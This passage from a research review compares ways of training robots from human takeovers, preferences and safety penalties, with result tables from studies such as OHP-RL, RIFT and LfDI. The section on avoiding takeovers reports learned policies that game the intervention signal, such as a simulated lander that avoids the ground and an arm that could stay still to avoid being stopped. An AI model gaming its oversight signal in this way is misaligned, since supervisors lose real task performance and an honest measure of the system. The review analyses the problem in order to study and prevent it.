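Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, tested learning from takeovers on a real Franka arm. The arm had to press a bell, push a ball and move a sandbag, and it earned a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. Whenever a person took over, the program stored their action as preferred and the robot's intended action as rejected. Training then moved the policy towards the first and away from the second, with a strength β that varied from state to state. In states where a person had intervened, the target for β was

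β = σ( Q(person's action) − Q(robot's current action) )

Q is the robot's estimate of the reward that follows an action, and σ turns a number into a value between 0 and 1. If Q is 0.5 higher for the person's action than for the robot's, β is 0.62. If the robot has since found an action whose Q is 0.5 higher than that of the person's action, β falls to 0.38, and the old correction has less influence. Training also pushes β towards 0 in states where the robot was acting on its own.

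The table shows how often the robot succeeded without help after training.

| Method | Press bell | Push ball | Move sandbag |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 64% | 26% | 12% |
| HACO, which ignores the task reward | 0% | 6% | 4% |
| HIL-SERL | 98% | 36% | 16% |
| SiLRI, which adds imitation of corrections | 100% | 46% | 66% |
| Modified PVP | 100% | 32% | 34% |
| OHP-RL | 100% | 70% | 68% |

OHP-RL had a clear lead only on the ball task, since SiLRI did almost as well with the sandbag. Takeovers alone were not enough. When Mo and colleagues removed the reinforcement learning from OHP-RL, its success on the bell task fell from 100% to 34%.

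Success also depended on what people did during a takeover. In the main sandbag experiment, they steered the arm back to a useful position. When they only moved it away from danger, success fell from 68% to 52% with OHP-RL and from 66% to 30% with SiLRI. A supervisor concentrating on safety might well only move the arm away from danger, so corrections that protect the robot may not teach it to do its task well.

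The arm had to press the bell from above, because a push from the side could tip it over. The arm's sensors measured force and torque, so software could have limited the sideways force, but none of the methods included such a limit. The experiment therefore can't show how many takeovers a simple constraint would have made unnecessary. Mo and colleagues tracked how often people intervened but did not report minutes of human time or count violations. *ReF-HIL* (2026), which covers five tasks on another real arm, likewise measures success, intervention and efficiency.

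### How a robot can avoid takeovers without doing its task

If a supervisor stops the coffee arm whenever the cup comes within half a metre of the seated person, an arm that never moves will never be stopped. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, analyse this problem. They write the rate of intervention under a policy π as

I(π) = E[ φ(s, a) ]

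where φ(s, a) is the probability that the person intervenes when the robot takes action a in state s. If the person objects to everything except the best action, only the best policy brings I down to zero. If they object to a single dangerous action, a vast number of policies do, and many of them are useless. In one simulation, a program stopped a lunar lander when it descended too fast near the ground. A lander trained with RLIF learned to stay away from the ground.

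Their method, RIFT, starts from a policy π₀ that already knows something about the task, often from imitating demonstrations. It solves

maximise E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( −φ(sₜ, aₜ) − ω KL(π ‖ π₀) ) ]

The KL term measures how much the new policy's choices differ from those of π₀, and ω sets its weight. Pronovost and colleagues prove that if some policy can avoid all interventions, then as ω approaches zero the robot solves a constrained problem, staying as close to π₀ as it can while avoiding every intervention.

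Here people's interventions supply the constraint and another source defines the task, which is close to how a hybrid separates the two. Pronovost and colleagues note that other information about the task could be added as extra reward terms, so a reward learned from comparisons would fit into the same formula.

They also tested what happens when stops come late or by mistake. The table shows how often the lander succeeded.

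| Condition | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate stops | 62% | 99% |
| Stops 8 steps late | 27% | 100% |
| Stops 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
| False alarms in 80% of runs | 47% | 92% |
| False alarms in 99% of runs | 59% | 61% |

RIFT depends on a useful starting policy. When it started from a policy trained only to avoid interventions, which succeeded nearly half the time, RIFT barely changed the success rate. All the supervisors were programs, and a fixed delay is much more regular than a person's lapses in attention.

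### When people react too late

Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, studied real delays by people supervising a simulated car. Several times, the supervisors did not react before something went wrong. At other times, they saw a mistake developing but waited to see whether the car would recover. Some took over too late to prevent a crash.

The robot can also learn the wrong behavior when a person takes over late. If the person grabs the wheel just before the car hits a tree, the robot learns to swerve around trees but not to stay on the road. In a test with a simulated humanoid and a scripted supervisor, HG-DAgger's average reward was 4,165 when it learned from prompt takeovers and 3,343 when it learned from the same amount of data with long takeover delays.

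In the LfDI method, people rate how late each takeover was, from 1 (a minor mistake) to 4 (a crash they could no longer prevent). LfDI uses these ratings to compare stretches of driving. It ranks one stretch as worse than another if a tolerant supervisor stopped the first and a stricter one let the second pass. It leaves the pair unranked if the supervisor who stopped the first was the stricter one. The method then fits a cost model to these comparisons with the Bradley-Terry formula and trains the policy to imitate people's driving while keeping the learned cost low.

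One baseline learned from people's comparisons of pairs of clips. The table shows the share of test drives that ended early because the car crashed, left the road or drove on the wrong side.

| Method | Highway | Roundabout | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| LfDI | 34% | 24% | 40% |
| Clip comparisons | 83% | 32% | 46% |
| HG-DAgger | 85% | 36% | 45% |

LfDI also completed the roundabout more often than the comparison method (72% against 65%), while the two were about equal at the intersection. On the highway, LfDI travelled 81% further before the drive ended or time ran out.

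This is close to a direct test of takeovers against preferences, but it is not conclusive. Learning from comparisons alone worked badly, so Zhu and colleagues also gave that method people's driving data, including the takeovers. They also matched the number of comparisons to the number of takeovers, rather than matching the human time required. The 2,200 comparisons for the highway would take 4.3 hours at 7 seconds each, while the 2,200 takeovers required someone to watch all the driving in between.

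Automatic labels contributed a lot to LfDI's result. Zhu and colleagues let the car drive some routes unsupervised, and the program labelled every crash or other early ending with the highest severity. Without these unsupervised drives, 50% of highway drives ended early instead of 34%. The labels took no human time, though collecting them on a real road would have required real crashes.

### Scripted teachers and real people

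According to Zhu and colleagues, most studies of preference learning in robotics use a program in place of people because human answers are expensive. A program also supplied the answers for many of the results in earlier sections, including most of those for PEBBLE, Residual Reward Models, RLSF and PbCRL. The substitution matters because people, unlike a program, get tired and change their minds.

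Cai and colleagues trained the same seven methods with human supervisors and with a neural network supervisor, which gives unusually direct evidence of the difference a human makes. The network took over whenever the predicted path contained a violation or the car was too slow.

| Method | Success after training by people | Success after training by network | Steps controlled by people | Steps controlled by network |
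|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPL | 76% | 80% | 29% | 20% |
| PVP | 46% | 56% | 49% | 25% |
| Thrifty-DAgger | 45% | 49% | 32% | 29% |
| Ensemble-DAgger | 36% | 41% | 38% | 32% |
| IWR | 23% | 33% | 52% | 27% |
| HACO | 11% | 36% | 63% | 26% |
| EIL | 1% | 11% | 69% | 39% |

Every method did worse when people supervised it than when the network did, by 4 to 25 percentage points, even though people controlled the car for more of the training. The people were also better drivers, completing 95% of drives compared with the network's 83%, but they were probably less consistent in when they took over and how they steered. Some of the gaps are small enough to be chance, but all are in the same direction. PPL's gap would probably be slightly larger with equal training, because the network supervised it for only 6,000 steps instead of 10,000.

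The ranking of the methods hardly changed, with only IWR and HACO swapping places. In this experiment, at least, tests with a scripted supervisor predicted fairly well which method was better, but poorly how well it would work with people. The gap between methods can also shrink. *STAR*'s lead over the best earlier method was large with a scripted teacher but at most a few percent with human answers.

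The network also happens to allow a comparison between human control and automated penalties. Cai and colleagues had trained it with a Lagrangian method for 20 million steps, using the simulator's own reward and safety costs. It completed 83% of drives, while PPL reached 76% after 10,000 steps and 12 minutes of a person's attention. Human control thus came close with 1/2,000 of the driving, which would be a major advantage on a real car but matters little in a fast simulator. The published table gives success rates but no violation counts for either method, so it doesn't show which was safer.

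### What a fair comparison must measure

Human time should be measured in minutes of attention, because supervision and comparisons use it differently. Supervising a robot takes a minute for every minute the robot runs. A person can answer preference queries hours later, in any order, and for several robots at once, at a rate of about 510 comparisons an hour. Supervising a million steps at ten per second would take 28 hours, whereas the 1,400 answers that PEBBLE used for four-legged walking take 2.7 hours. Somebody or something would still have to keep the robot safe during the other 25 hours.

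Researchers should use the same sensors to count violations during training for every method, including methods that don't learn from those sensors. They should also distinguish human takeovers that prevent a collision from those that come too late. If researchers record only the intervention rate, an inattentive supervisor can make a robot look more capable than it is.

After training, the supervisor should stop intervening so that the test measures what the robot has learned. If the robot will keep its safety filter in normal use, researchers should leave the filter on during the test and count how often it intervenes. When violations are rare, such tests need many runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between violation rates of 1% and 3%, researchers would need about 750 runs per method.

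A comparison should report task success alongside rule violations, because a robot can avoid violations by standing still. People should also rate the finished behaviour without knowing which method produced it, as in the driving tests by Gong and colleagues. Without such ratings, the comparison leaves out the comfort and style that preference learning is meant to improve.

### The evidence side by side

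None of the studies above tests a hybrid method, preference-only learning and human control on the same robot with equal human time. The table combines results from different robots and tasks, so the numbers within a row can't be used to rank the approaches. It shows what kind of evidence exists for each approach. The hybrid column includes any method that combines preferences with a separate safety signal. A dash means none of these studies provides a comparable figure.

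| | Hybrid | Preferences only | Penalties only | Human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human time | Real robot: 15 minutes for 20 trials (CrashPBO) | Simulation: 200 answers, about 23 minutes (PEBBLE) | – | Simulation: 12 minutes (PPL) |
| Violations during training | Real robot: 4 of 20 trials failed (CrashPBO) | Real robot: 8 of 20 trials failed (same pendulum) | – | Simulation: none, for simple dangers (Atari games) |
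| Violations afterwards | Real robot: near collisions in 10% of runs (*FLoRA*) | – | Simulation: 0.4 to 8.1 per episode (SafeVLA) | Simulation: 24% to 40% of drives ended early (LfDI) |
| Task success | Real robot: 65% (*FLoRA*) | Real robot: 90% pushing, 0% picking up (PEBBLE) | Real robot: 70% without a collision (*SafeDojo*) | Real robot: 68% to 100% (OHP-RL) |
| People's judgements | Simulation: 83% to 87% of drives safe (PreSa) | Simulation: 73% to 80% of drives safe | – | – |

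The hybrid column looks stronger than it is, because there is very little evidence from real robots on combining measured limits with real people's comparisons. In CrashPBO and PreSa, people supplied both the safety signal and the preferences. *FLoRA* used an automatic safety system, but a scripted teacher answered its preference queries. In the driving study by Theiner and colleagues, the automated signal measured preference rather than danger.

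Preference studies often don't measure safety. The experiments with Residual Reward Models, for example, reported only task success. The human-control studies didn't compare PPL or OHP-RL with a robot that had an automatic cost limit. A limit on contact force or speed might have prevented many of the takeovers, or it might have restricted the robot so much that people had to step in more often.

### Where each approach is strongest

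Learning from preferences alone makes most sense when people can easily recognise good behaviour but can't write it down, and when failures do no harm. The simulated backflip that needed 50 human answers is a good example. Safety limits would add little there, because a simulated fall damages nothing and people can see it.

Penalties and constraints can be enough when engineers can measure everything that matters. The wheeled-legged robot Tachyon 3 learned to stand up without anyone comparing clips, because joint angles and contacts defined the task completely. This approach also suits long training in simulation, where no person could watch every step.

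The case for a hybrid is strongest when training is long, the physical dangers are known and people care how the robot moves, as with the coffee arm. Sensors can detect contact and spills throughout training, and people can spend their limited time judging how close and how fast the cup should pass. The same contact and spill limits can then be used for many users with different preferences.

Human control is the safer choice when nobody can list the dangers in advance or no sensor can detect them. For example, a sandbag changes shape as the arm lifts it, and a person may see it slipping before any measurement crosses a threshold. In the first trials of new hardware, a cable may snag or a part may come loose in a way no one thought to check. These trials are usually short enough for a person to watch closely throughout.

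Supervision only works if the person has time to act and the robot has a safe way to stop. An arm moving at 250 mm per second, the limit that ISO 10218 sets for manual mode, travels 25 cm while a person takes one second to react. At 1 m per second it travels a metre, which could be further than the distance to the person in the chair. A slow arm can usually stop in place, but a quadcopter or a running robot will fall if its motors stop, so the supervisor has to steer it to safety. An automatic speed limit is worth keeping even under human control, because it gives the supervisor time to react.
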